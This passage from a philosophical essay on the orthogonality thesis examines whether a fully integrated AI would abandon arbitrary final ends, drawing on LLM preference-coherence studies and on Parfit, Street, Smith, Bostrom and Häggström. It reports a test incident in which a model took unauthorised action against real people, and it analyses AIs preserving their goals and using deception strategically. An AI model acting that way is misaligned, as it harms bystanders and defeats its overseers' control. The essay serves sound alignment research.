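More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes, as the formula for V(A) requires. The researchers then described simple processes in which one state could lead to another. Larger models' values for the intermediate states more closely matched the rewards those states led to. This is some evidence that larger models are better at valuing a means by what it leads to.

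But an agent can have a consistent ranking and still lag. Suppose an overtrained rat has cached values of 1 for pressing a lever, 0.5 for pulling a chain and 0 for resting. Any set of numbers like this ranks the options without cycles, even if the pellets from the lever now make the rat ill. To detect lag, researchers would have to change a fact the model had relied on and see whether its preferences changed accordingly. Outcome devaluation does this with rats, but Mazeika and colleagues' comparisons do not.

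*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) came closer to testing whether models act as unified agents by changing the options. A model that prefers a treatment that relieves a disease to a new museum should, other things being equal, also prefer a treatment that cures the disease to the museum. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and the same 30 alternatives. A model passed on an alternative only if it never became less likely to choose the outcome as the outcome improved.

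The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on did best, at 80.1 per cent. Yet when asked to choose between two versions from the same ladder, models chose the better one about 97 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 with reasoning did so 99.4 per cent of the time but passed only 58.6 per cent of the comparisons with outside alternatives. For example, it could judge the cure better than the relief, yet be less likely to choose the cure over the museum than to choose the relief over the museum.

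That looks like the kind of disunity that an AI would not have, according to step 3 of the modularity argument, because a judgment the model makes in one comparison does not guide its choice in another. The test is very strict, though, because a single small dip over seven versions counts as a failure. There was still a statistically reliable trend across the ladder in 77 per cent of comparisons. The test is also lenient in one respect, since a model passes if its choices never change. Claude Opus 4.6's average responses were notably flat, so some of its high score may reflect insensitivity to how good the outcome was.

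Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, Ajayi and colleagues did not find that coherence increased with model size. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each of three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed.

| GPT-5.4 model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3 | 58.6 |

Mini did better than the larger standard model with or without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, may make the smaller model more coherent.

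Reasoning made a large difference to all three. In this, the models resemble the people who gave an old, practised response when hurried and the correct one when they had more time. The difference is easier to explain if the models were relying on quick estimates than if a fixed barrier kept information out. But GLM-4.5's pass rate fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent with reasoning on. GPT-5.4's rose from 56 to 90 per cent on questions about life and species, but only from 7 to 10 per cent on religion.

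Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models do badly on religion and personal freedom because the people whose writing they learned from disagree about these subjects. If so, the models could be inconsistent because they learned many people's values, even if they have no modules and enough time to think.

*AI Revealed Preferences* tests which tasks models choose rather than which outcomes they say they prefer. Like Mazeika and colleagues, it finds that more capable models have more coherent preferences. It also cites other research from 2026 that found only moderate coherence in models' choices. These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Ajayi and colleagues, because a model may become better at ranking a fixed set of options without becoming better at keeping its preferences consistent when the options change.

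### Which thing would have to be unified?

A model's preferences can also depend on the job it is doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares five models in five deployment contexts and finds that their rankings of 15 countries on six traits shifted substantially between contexts. It describes a model's preferences as a set of stances, one for each context. Some variation would be reasonable. Someone may rank countries differently when planning a holiday than when choosing where to open a factory, because different facts matter. But a unified agent should give the same ranking when the context is irrelevant to the trait.

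Ajayi and colleagues mention the view that a language model is a superposition of many possible characters. On that view, the character in a given conversation could have well-integrated beliefs and desires even if the network that produces it does not. Step 3 of the modularity argument could refer to either the network or the character, and evidence of disunity in one is not necessarily evidence of disunity in the other.

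The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a test in which a model took unauthorised action against real people who were not involved in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers replayed the incident in simulation, the model often acted the same way, even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people.

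The model may have made its decision without taking its own judgment into account, which would be a lack of integration. Or it may have considered that judgment and given it little weight. In that case, the model would be more like Yudkowsky's second traffic controller, which can fully understand that a faster route kills pedestrians and still want that route.

The models in these experiments are therefore only partly unified. Many rank outcomes fairly consistently, but their judgment on one question often has too little effect on their answer to another. Step 3 is not true of them, though it might be true of later models. A perfectly integrated agent would have none of these failures by definition, so how often today's models fail is not evidence about which final ends it could have. For example, a model that passed all of Ajayi and colleagues' comparisons could still want paperclips above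 all else, as long as it always preferred more of them.

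## Thought experiments about coherent agents with strange ends

Suppose engineers built an AI with none of these failures. It would use each of its beliefs in every decision the belief bears on, and its preferences would never conflict. Whether it could still want paperclips above all else would depend on step 5 of the modularity argument, the claim that the facts count against arbitrary final ends. No such AI exists to test, so philosophers have imagined people who know all the relevant facts, reason well and want something bizarre, and have asked whether anything is wrong with them.

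### Agony on a Tuesday

The best-known example is a hedonist in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) who does not mind agony if it falls on a future Tuesday, but cares equally about every other part of his future. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. When Tuesday arrives, he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him.

Parfit removes every false belief that might explain this choice. The man knows that the operation will hurt more on Tuesday, that he is the person it will hurt, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. He has no other belief that would justify his indifference, which Parfit calls "a bare fact". Hume allowed that a desire could be criticized for resting on a false belief or for leading to useless means, but neither criticism applies here. Better communication between the parts of his mind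 would not help the man either, because he has all the facts in view when he books the operation.

Parfit still thinks the man is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains, because the fact that it will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. By "irrational" Parfit means open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. He thinks Hume was wrong to assume that reasoning is concerned only with beliefs, because there are reasons for acting as well as for believing. When a woman helps a stranger, her reason is usually that he needs help, not that she wants to help him. A desire is open to criticism if nothing about its object is worth wanting.

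This standard is fairly tolerant. Nobody is irrational for loving or hating cold showers. Parfit even approves of Thomas Nagel's example of a whim to smuggle some parsley to the moon, since a person might just like the idea. He thinks the clearest failures are those that draw an arbitrary line. He imagines a man who cares half as much about any pain more than a year away, and so would rather have three weeks of pain in thirteen months than two weeks in eleven months. Another man gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home, but nothing to those a quarter of a mile further out. By this standard, an AI that liked to make the occasional paperclip might only have a whim, but one that preferred making one more paperclip to ending someone's agony would be harder to defend.

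None of this implies that the man would change if he thought harder. Parfit discusses a theory on which people have most reason to do what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, were thinking clearly and were free from distorting influences. Such a person is close to a perfectly integrated agent. A supporter of the theory might say that nobody in that condition would have an irrational desire. Parfit answers that this could be true by definition, but the supporter would first have to decide which desires are irrational. It could instead be a prediction, but he thinks it is hard to know whether it is true.

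The last step of the modularity argument is the claim that a unified AI would drop its arbitrary ends. This claim depends in the same way on what "unified" means. If it means having no arbitrary ends, the claim is trivial. If it means that information flows freely within the AI, the claim is a prediction, and judging an end to be irrational does not support that prediction.

### Street's defence of the indifferent man

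Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) disputes Parfit's verdict. As a constructivist, she thinks facts about what a person has reason to do consist in what follows from that person's own judgments about what matters. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes one of her examples, in which a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chilli and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. If the chilli contains nuts and she is allergic to them, the second judgment takes priority because it supports and is supported by far more of what she values.

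On Street's view, a desire can be mistaken because it conflicts with something the agent cares about more deeply. But if a strange desire coheres with everything else the agent values, she thinks there is no further standard by which it could be mistaken.

Whether Parfit's man is coherent depends on the details. Richard Yetter Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, sets out two versions that Street distinguishes. In the first, which matches Parfit's wording, the man's preferences change at midnight. Suppose he has a mild operation booked for Wednesday. On Monday he would pay a pound to move it to Tuesday, even though it would then be agonising. On Tuesday morning he would pay another pound to move it back. He would then have his original operation and be two pounds poorer. Defenders of the modularity argument could fairly refuse to call this man unified, although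 no part of him lacks information.

In Street's second version, the man, whom she calls Indy, stays indifferent to his pain on Tuesday itself. She supposes that some odd evolutionary history has left him with a weekly cycle in which he becomes detached from his pain every Tuesday, as a Buddhist monk might on hot coals. Since pain does not trouble him on Tuesdays, it seems sensible enough for him to schedule it for that day.

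Chappell objects that Indy differs from the man Parfit had in mind. Locked in a dungeon with no calendar, Indy could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. His preferences may therefore depend on how much he suffers rather than on the name of the day. Chappell proposes a third man, whose pain feels the same all week and whose preferences refer to Tuesday as such.

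Chappell offers a choice to tell the two apart. A machine can make Indy suffer intensely on Tuesday, after brainwashing him into thinking it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself, or it can make him suffer moderately on Wednesday. If Indy picks Wednesday, he had only been able to avoid suffering on Tuesdays by detaching himself, and was never indifferent to it. If he picks Tuesday, Chappell thinks he looks as irrational as ever.

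Chappell is right that Indy's apparent sanity does not carry over to the third man. But his verdict on the third man rests on an intuition, and Street could agree that the man chooses agony while denying that he makes an error. The third man's preferences are consistent, which is what matters for the modularity argument. He might count each unit of pain as −1 on most days and as 0 on Tuesdays. A hundred units on Tuesday would score 0 and one unit on Wednesday would score −1. He could rank every possible future on this scale without contradicting himself, and no trader could take his money by waiting for midnight.

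### Gibbard's Caligula

In *Morality as Consistency in Living* (1999), Allan Gibbard discusses lectures in which Christine Korsgaard argued that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, in herself and in everyone else. Gibbard imagines an ideally coherent Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. Consistency would make him pursue that aim more thoroughly without making him kind.

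Parfit's complaint about arbitrary lines does not obviously apply to Caligula, who may want everyone to suffer equally, on every day of the week and at any distance from Rome. A critic has to say that suffering is not worth causing, which is a claim about what matters. The paperclip maximiser resembles Caligula because it applies one simple goal everywhere.

Opponents of constructivism use the example against Street, because her view seems to imply that a coherent Caligula has reason to torture people. She accepts this, but thinks it sounds less absurd once people imagine the case in detail, because a creature with no aim but torture would be very unlike any cruel human they have heard of. Everyone else would still have their own reasons to stop him.

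We can ask whether these characters are possible and, separately, whether they are at fault. The examples are good evidence that coherence alone does not rule out strange ends. The scale that gives Tuesday pain no weight comes close to proving this, at least for the kind of coherence that decision theory requires. The examples are weaker evidence about which very intelligent minds could exist, because we can describe minds we would not expect to meet, such as a genius who is right about everything except evolution, which she denies.

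On the second question, people's intuitions conflict, and the creatures are so unlike humans that readers may be giving them ordinary motives without noticing. Even if Parfit's intuition is correct, it is hard to use as evidence against orthogonality. He wanted to refute followers of Hume who say that a desire is open to criticism only if it involves some error of belief, so the man has to know everything relevant and still be indifferent to his Tuesdays. If more intelligence would cure him, he must lack some insight, and the followers of Hume could blame his indifference on that lack.

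### Smith on what ideal agents would want

Michael Smith has tried to show that ideal agents would agree on at least some of their ends. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues that a person has a reason to do something if everyone would, if fully rational, want it done in that person's circumstances. Fully rational people have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate well. For Smith, deliberating well includes looking for general desires that would unify and justify more specific ones. A woman who wants to help her sister, her neighbour and a man she met on a train may come to want to help people in need, and then find that she wants to help many others too. Smith thinks this process can create and destroy desires for things for their own sake, and that everyone who completed it would end up with the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances.

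The main objection is that the result of this process seems to depend on the desires an agent starts with. Caligula might also start with desires about a few particular people, and unify them by coming to want everyone to suffer. Smith supports convergence by pointing to the agreement that moral argument has sometimes produced, but that agreement is among humans, who start with similar needs and sympathies. If fully rational agents would not converge, his own analysis implies that nobody has any reasons of the kind he describes.

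*Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (Davis 2016) sets out the steps of Smith's later argument, which depends less on hope. Anyone who understands what a toaster is knows roughly what makes one toaster better than another, and Smith thinks the same is true of agents. A good agent is good at knowing the world it lives in and at realising its final desires there. An ideal agent would do both fully, and in a wide range of circumstances.

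An agent's ability to satisfy its desires can conflict with its ability to know the world. Suppose an agent wants, for its own sake, to believe that its village is the finest in the country. If it could satisfy this desire in all circumstances, it would hold the belief even when the evidence was against it. Smith thinks an ideal agent would not have this conflict if an additional desire could prevent it. A desire not to interfere with its own thinking would do so, as long as it was stronger than the desire about the village.

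The same interference could affect the agent's future thinking, so an ideal agent would also want to protect its abilities over time. An agent that reasons well in all sorts of circumstances has to rely on others not to interfere, and Smith argues that it would be arbitrary for the agent to care about its own reasoning but not theirs. He concludes that every ideal agent would want to leave the reasoning of others alone and help them have the ability to reason.

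This argument for step 5 relies most on unity, because it derives a final end from what a mind needs to avoid being divided. Its early steps are plausible. An agent that wanted above all to believe something false about its village would have an end that conflicted with its own integration. But a desire for paperclips creates no such conflict, since accurate beliefs about steel and wire help to satisfy it.

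The weakest step extends the argument from the agent's own reasoning to everyone else's, which Davis calls controversial for arguments of this type. A paperclip maximiser that depends on its neighbours has reason to want them not to interfere with it. It does not follow that it has reason not to interfere with them, especially if it is much more powerful. Smith says that treating similar cases differently is arbitrary, but an agent can be arbitrary and still perfectly consistent, as a man can be who refuses to help flood victims because they live just over a mile away.

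Davis adds that any agent might come to depend on any other, so agents who all care about everyone's reasoning would be more secure than agents who care only about those nearby. But an agent could gain this security by belonging to such a group without sharing the concern itself, as long as the other members cared.

Philosophers have also asked why an agent should care about being a poor example of its kind. A paperclip maximiser might make more paperclips by falling short of Smith's ideal. Even if the argument succeeded completely, Smith allows that ideal agents could have many different final desires, so one of them could devote itself to paperclips, provided that it respected and supported the reasoning of others. Davis also notes that the resulting obligations concern rational capacities, not well-being. The argument would therefore not oblige an ideal agent to relieve the pain of an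 animal that could not reason.

### Would a superintelligence discover what is worth wanting?

Other critics of orthogonality appeal less to coherence than to what a rational agent would discover. They argue that the man with the Tuesday operation, if he were fully rational, would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would begin to care about pain on Tuesdays. Likewise, they argue that if there are objective truths about what is worth pursuing, a machine far cleverer than any human would find out that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goal.

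The critics reject the obvious reply that the machine might only become better at choosing means. They argue that an AI able to take over the world would have to be good at reasoning in general. It would know calculus and that there can be no married bachelors, though it could not have learned either by experiment. They see no reason why the same ability should fail with moral facts. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce, but humans have used the general reasoning it gave them to conclude that indifference to future Tuesdays is irrational. An AI that had studied moral philosophy closely enough to manipulate people would also have read every argument against its own goal.

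Clever psychopaths seem to count against this view. The critics reply that weakness of will can stop humans from doing what they see they have most reason to do, and that a fully rational AI wouldn't have this weakness. This reply is close to the modularity argument, in which bad behaviour also comes from a defect that a better organised mind would lack. But it applies only to people who accept that they should care about others and fail to, whereas a psychopath may have a strong will and see no reason to care about anyone.

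Moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, do not have to accept the argument from discovery. Chappell, a realist who agrees with Parfit about the Tuesday case, contributed an essay on moral knowledge to *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), a collection of responses to Parfit. He thinks that people can reasonably take themselves to be on the right track in ethics because of the beliefs they start from, and that general intelligence alone would not have put them there.

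For realists of this kind, "rational" can mean following good procedures, such as weighing evidence and avoiding contradictions, or it can mean responding to the reasons that actually exist, which is nearer to wisdom. Suppose one reasoner starts out sure that pain matters whoever feels it, and another starts out sure that only paperclips matter. Both become more coherent as they remove their inconsistencies. If there are many coherent sets of beliefs about what matters, most of them must be false, and a reasoner who holds a false one may never find a contradiction that reveals the error.

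The critics think this underrates reasoning, which they say can also reveal truths that don't follow from what people already believe. Someone who saw nothing wrong with indifference to Tuesdays might see the problem after reflection. Their best evidence is the comparison with mathematics, but the two are not closely alike. A careful reasoner can discover that a belief about what is possible is false if it leads to a contradiction, but Caligula's values do not seem to contain one. Many brilliant philosophers disagree with one another, which suggests that intelligence is not sufficient for moral insight, though it may be necessary. Perhaps a superintelligence would settle their disputes, but people who expect this are already assuming that intelligence can settle moral disputes.

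In the discussion under *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), Chappell considers a sceptic who wants him to defend all his moral beliefs at once without relying on any of them. He replies that people can test a few beliefs against the rest but cannot doubt the whole system at once. He adds that what matters about the system may be whether it accurately reflects the facts. An AI that started out valuing paperclips could defend its beliefs in the same way. If Chappell is right about the facts, the AI would be mistaken, but it could not discover this by checking its beliefs against one another.

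### Bostrom's routes to orthogonality

Bostrom does not need to settle this dispute, because his thesis is about intelligence, not rationality. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers mean more by it than he means by "intelligence." He illustrates the difference with Parfit's man, who could plan his operations flawlessly, and so be highly intelligent, even if he lacked some sensitivity to objective reasons that full rationality requires. Bostrom prefers the narrower idea because he wants to know what different systems would do, and a machine could be very powerful even if it failed every test of good sense.

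This wording does not make the thesis true by definition, because great skill at prediction might bring beliefs about what is good, and those beliefs might necessarily change what the agent wanted. Bostrom describes several ways the thesis could hold despite that objection.

One route is Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate. Integration makes no difference to this route, because spreading a belief to every part of the mind does not give the belief any motivating force.

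Bostrom adds that the thesis does not depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have "standing desires of some sufficient, overriding strength". Integration seems most likely to rule out this way of keeping a strange end. Suppose an AI believes that making paperclips is worthless, and this belief alone gives it a motive of strength 3 to stop. It also has a standing desire of strength 10 to make paperclips, so it carries on. That desire is recalcitrant by definition, because it persists against the AI's own judgment. If recalcitrance comes from barriers inside a mind (step 2 of the modularity argument), an AI without barriers should not have such a desire.

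But we can explain what this AI does without a barrier. The belief about paperclips reached the decision and contributed its 3, but was outweighed. If integration requires only that beliefs reach every desire and decision they bear on, the AI is fully integrated. Similarly, the drinker who knows all about his liver can take it into account and still want the whisky.

A stricter definition of a unified agent could require each of its desires to be as strong as the agent judges it should be. An AI that judged paperclips worthless would then stop wanting them. This requirement resembles the idea that a rational agent's desires match its beliefs about the good. It needs its own defence, because an agent could share all its information perfectly among its parts and still fail to meet this requirement. It would also have no effect on an AI that thought paperclips were well worth having, or that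 had no opinion about their worth.

That leads to a third route, in which an AI could have any level of intelligence without ever acquiring the motivating beliefs. Integration does not rule this out, because it cannot supply beliefs that the AI lacks.

The last route is Bostrom's suggestion that a highly intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it worked like a belief or a desire. The definition of a perfectly integrated agent concerns how beliefs affect desires, so it would not apply to such a system. But the system might still steer the world very effectively towards more paperclips. Because the orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, it holds if even one of these routes is possible.

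To threaten the thesis, then, the modularity argument would need all of the following to be true:

1. There are truths about what is worth wanting for its own sake, and they count against ends such as making paperclips.
2. Every sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe these truths.
3. Believing them motivates an agent without help from any desire it already has.
4. This motivation would prevail over the agent's existing desires.

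Integration is relevant only to the fourth claim, and only if it includes the rule about the strength of desires. The other three are about ethics, knowledge and motivation, and how well an AI's parts communicate is not evidence for any of them. They are not absurd. Someone who gave each of the four claims an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together about a 41 per cent chance. She could reasonably deny that the orthogonality thesis is obvious, but she would be unwise to rely on an AI's intelligence to make the AI good.

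Critics can also fall back on a weaker claim, that the AIs people are likely to build would usually come to care about the right things. This claim doesn't require moral facts. A person who vividly imagines life as a slave may become less willing to support slavery, and a mind built along human lines might respond similarly to what it learned. The effect seems to depend on the sympathies the mind starts with, as Sinhababu argued about the two students and the film. It is also harder to see what more an AI would have to learn about turning people into paperclips before it objected. A claim about likely AIs doesn't contradict Bostrom's thesis, which is about possible ones.

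In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong sets aside the dispute about moral facts and argues from the machines that engineers could build. He first narrows the thesis to exclude exceptions like those Bostrom allows. He then argues that anyone who denies the narrower thesis must believe there is some goal for which neither reward training nor evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent that pursued it. They must also believe that a society with enormous resources would have to fail even if it tried for a million years to design such an agent.

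One of Armstrong's designs combines an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions, with an AI of roughly human ability that wants paperclips. The second AI asks the oracle what each available action would lead to and chooses the one that yields the most paperclips. Together they make a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Armstrong argues that if orthogonality were false, it would have to be impossible to build oracles.

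Believers in the modularity argument can reply, as others cannot, that the combined machine is divided. The oracle may know that paperclips are worthless and be able to report this if asked, but its partner queries it only about consequences. In a unified mind, that knowledge would reach the part that chooses. This reply protects their claim about perfectly integrated agents but concedes Bostrom's claim about intelligent ones. It would also mean that anyone could keep a superintelligence making paperclips by isolating its decisions from its knowledge of what matters.

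## How a fully integrated agent's ends could still change

A perfectly integrated paperclip maximiser might stop wanting paperclips even if Hume is right that no fact can refute a final end. His argument limits only what reasoning about facts alone can do to an end. New information can still show an agent that two of its ends conflict, help it make a vague end more specific, or give it a reason to adopt a different one, all without showing that it was wrong to want what it did.

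### Ends that conflict or need filling in

A farmer wants, for its own sake, to treat her two sons equally. She also wants to keep the farm in one piece. For years she assumes she can do both, because one son could borrow enough to buy out the other. Then a surveyor tells her the land would never support the loan. If her mind were divided, she might keep promising both equal shares and an undivided farm. Integration would prevent that, but it would not settle which end should yield. The surveyor's report refutes only her belief that the two ends are compatible. If she leaves the whole farm to the elder son, she may still wish she could have treated the younger one equally, in which case she has changed her plans but not her ends.

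Other conflicts do not depend on new information about the world. Suppose someone prefers a quiet life to fame, fame to wealth, and wealth to a quiet life. Bostrom suggests that some people might want to modify their final goals to reduce inconsistencies, and this person has a reason to change something. Reversing any one of the three preferences would remove the inconsistency, so consistency alone does not determine which one she should change.

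Learning facts can change an agent's ends more when those ends are vague. Suppose a retired teacher wants to do something for her town but has no project in mind. She learns that the food bank has more volunteers than it can use and that the library is about to close, and she comes to want to keep the library open. For her, this is now what doing something for the town consists in, rather than a separate means to it. The philosophers Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins, and later Henry Richardson, argued that people often deliberate about their ends in this way, a view called specificationism.

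Petersen (2016) applies the view to machines in *Superintelligence as superethical*. Engineers who tell an AI to maximise paperclips have not told it whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy they snap at first use, or clips in a computer simulation. They could not settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn the answers.

It is hard to see how a fully integrated agent could change its final ends by learning. To learn that one version of a final end is better than another, the agent needs a standard, and then meeting that standard seems to be its real final end. Without a standard, any change it makes is arbitrary, so it has not learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, and *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) still lists it among three philosophical problems in teaching values to a machine.

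He answers in the earlier paper that the standard can be coherence, or how well the agent's ends and beliefs fit together. Coherence is too formal to count as an end, but it excludes some ways of specifying one. An AI cannot coherently aim to make tiny paperclips while prohibiting them, or to make paperclips from a material it believes does not exist.

Coherence still leaves many choices open. The teacher could have chosen to save the swimming pool instead. Whatever she chose had to be a way of doing something for the town, so the facts clarified her end without giving her an unrelated one. A Caligula with a vague wish for people to suffer could settle on particular cruelties in the same way.

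A new theory can also discard the concepts an agent used to define its end. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. One of them might have wanted, for its own sake, to collect "dephlogisticated air". That gas was oxygen, so he could carry his end over to the new chemistry with little loss. A rival who wanted to collect phlogiston itself could not do this, because phlogiston does not exist. In 2011 Peter de Blanc proposed a mathematical way of carrying a goal from an old model of the world to a new one, and Bostrom regards such a step as a change in how the agent represents its goal. The new theory comes close to refuting the rival's end, but Hume allowed that facts can remove a desire for something that does not exist.

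### Finding out what one wants

A man believes he goes to church out of devotion. He moves to a village whose church has no choir, and within a month he has stopped going and does not miss it. He concludes that he used to go for the singing. If he is right, his end has stayed the same and only his belief about it has changed. Bostrom distinguishes such discoveries from cases in which people change their ends. An observer may struggle to tell the two apart, since the man could have been devout until he moved. A perfectly integrated agent might also make such discoveries, because integration does not guarantee that its beliefs about its own desires are true.

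Engineers could deliberately build in this kind of uncertainty. Petersen discusses a design that Bostrom favours, in which an AI considers many possible utility functions and weights each by the probability that it is the right one. Suppose such an AI thinks there is a 0.7 chance that its designers wanted usable paperclips and a 0.3 chance that they wanted anything shaped like a paperclip. A usable clip scores 1, because it counts either way, and a useless one scores 0.3. If the AI can make either ten useless clips or two usable ones with the same resources, it makes the useless ones, which score 3 in total against 2. Then it reads an old memo and raises the first probability to 0.9. Ten useless clips now score only 1, so it makes the usable ones.

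The factory AI applied the same test throughout, trying to find out what its designers wanted, though someone watching might think it had changed its mind about what matters. That test has the same role as the fixed utility function in the case of the patient with the inert drug. An AI with a different test might have read the memo and carried on as before. Petersen adds that it is a mystery how anyone could write such a test in detail.

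Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, suspects that a lack of self-knowledge explains much of people's flexibility about their goals. They are unsure what their final ends are, or whether they have any, so they try different ways of life until one suits them. He contrasts them with a superintelligent AI that knows exactly what it wants. If he is right, the fact that people change their goals is weak evidence about what that AI would do. But an AI might become very capable without that self-knowledge. The language models that ranked countries differently from one job to the next show little sign of having it.

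Some ends begin as means. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill observed that people first want money for what it will buy, and some then come to want it for itself. He thought that a love of virtue could develop in the same way. The psychologist Gordon Allport later called this functional autonomy, and one of his examples was a former sailor who still craves the sea after he has stopped earning his living there. If the change is complete, the person still wants the thing after learning that it has lost its use. A miser who would throw away his banknotes once he understood that they were worthless still wants money as a means, but one who would go on treasuring them has made hoarding a final end. The second miser's persistence is terminal, though it looks like instrumental lag. Yudkowsky's cleanly causal goal system could not change in this way, since its subgoals are only predictions.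 But an agent might turn a means into an end before it became integrated, and integration would then give it no reason to give up that end.

### Rewriting an end on purpose

An agent normally has good reason to keep its final ends. If it wants paperclips, for example, a future self that no longer wants them will make fewer. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. Häggström considers a paperclip-making AI that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. The AI would need a criterion for choosing between the two goals, and since it would still want paperclips, it would favor the goal that led to more of them. That would usually be the goal it already had.

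The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above making paperclips and see that ecosystems are worthier. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a true paperclip maximiser. Its end would have been to make paperclips until it found something better, by some measure it already accepted. Such conditional ends do exist. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* mentions an AI that wants one thing if a conjecture about prime numbers is true and another if it is false. Proving the conjecture would change what this AI did without changing its end. But Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final ends are possible.

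Even an agent that judges everything by its present end may have reason to give that end up. Bostrom points out that others may trust an agent more if they can see that it values keeping its word for its own sake. They may also have preferences about the agent's ends, which it could have reason to satisfy or frustrate. An agent might have an end about its own ends, such as becoming compassionate. Or part of its end might take up a lot of memory and be so unlikely to matter that deleting it would be worthwhile.

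Bostrom's human example is a person who decides to have a child. She may not particularly like children, but she predicts that she will come to value this one for its own sake. She may want to be someone who cares about another person in that way, or she may want the experience of being a parent, which includes this change in her ends. Either way, she has a reason to acquire an end she does not yet have.

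In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser, reads its code and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its end. Its reason for doing so comes from the end it is replacing, not from learning anything bad about paperclips.

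Häggström notes that an agent following either of the two classical theories of rational decision would give in, but one following functional decision theory apparently would not. That theory is a controversial newer approach, intended partly for agents that want to make themselves immune to blackmail.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* identifies three conditions that hold in most cases of strategic rewriting. The agent expects that changing its end will serve the old one better, it cares how others will treat it, and they can see at least part of what it wants. Suppose an AI values Alice's cooperation at 10 and promises her a reward it values at 3. Once she has cooperated, it would do better to keep the reward. She foresees this and refuses, so the AI gets nothing. If it visibly gives itself a strong aversion to breaking promises, she will cooperate and it will gain 7.

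An agent would not always want to become incapable of lying, however. Suppose an AI guards a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If an attacker cannot tell which it is, he will only raid the surrounding fields, and the AI will lose 10. An AI known to be honest would announce that a strong castle was strong, and the attacker would leave it alone. But its silence would then reveal that a castle was weak, so the attacker would destroy it and the AI would lose 100. The honest AI would lose 50 on average, compared with 10 for an AI that everybody knew to be a liar.

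A series of sensible changes can also end badly. In another of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each rewrites its end to give equal weight to both products. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt the same attitudes. The following invented figures show how this could end badly.

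| Outcome | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by the original end | Value by the shared end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Joins the alliance | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Fights the third AI | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Gives in to the third AI | 0 | 400 | 0 | 200 |

The paperclip maximiser joins the alliance because 150 is better than 100. Later it gives in because 200 is better than 60 by its new end. It finishes with no paperclips and a dislike of them, although it agreed to both changes and reasoned correctly each time. As a precaution, the paper suggests that when the AI first rewrites its end, it could also give itself a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original end.

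An agent might also change its ends by accident, and being fully integrated would not prevent this. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, argues that no agent can have a perfect model of the world, so it might do something without foreseeing that this would change what it wanted.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* treats an AI's deliberate rewriting of its own ends as a challenge to what it calls strong orthogonality, the claim that more or less any end is compatible with any level of intelligence in any environment. An AI with no serious rivals would have little reason to change its ends. But if there were many equally matched AIs and falling slightly behind meant death, each might have to give up almost all of its original end in favour of whatever won it allies. These examples don't contradict the weak version of the thesis, which requires only that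 a given end and level of intelligence be compatible in some environment. They do make it riskier to predict an AI's future ends from its current ones.

### Can an agent's ends be independent of its understanding?

When an agent deliberately rewrites its end, the old end gives it the reason to do so. Some critics of orthogonality think that understanding can change an end without a reason from the old one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates two claims, which helps in judging these critics' arguments. The first, which is all Bostrom needs, is that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible. The second is that high intelligence is almost equally likely to come with any motivation.

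Totschnig (2020) argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that what an agent's goal means depends on how the agent understands the world. He considers Petersen's question of whether an object still counts as a paperclip if the AI has used up all the paper and everyone who might clip it. A technical definition would not settle such questions for good, because it would refer to units like the metre, which is itself defined using scientific theories that the AI might overturn. The AI could therefore keep the instruction to maximise paperclips and end up doing something its makers never imagined.

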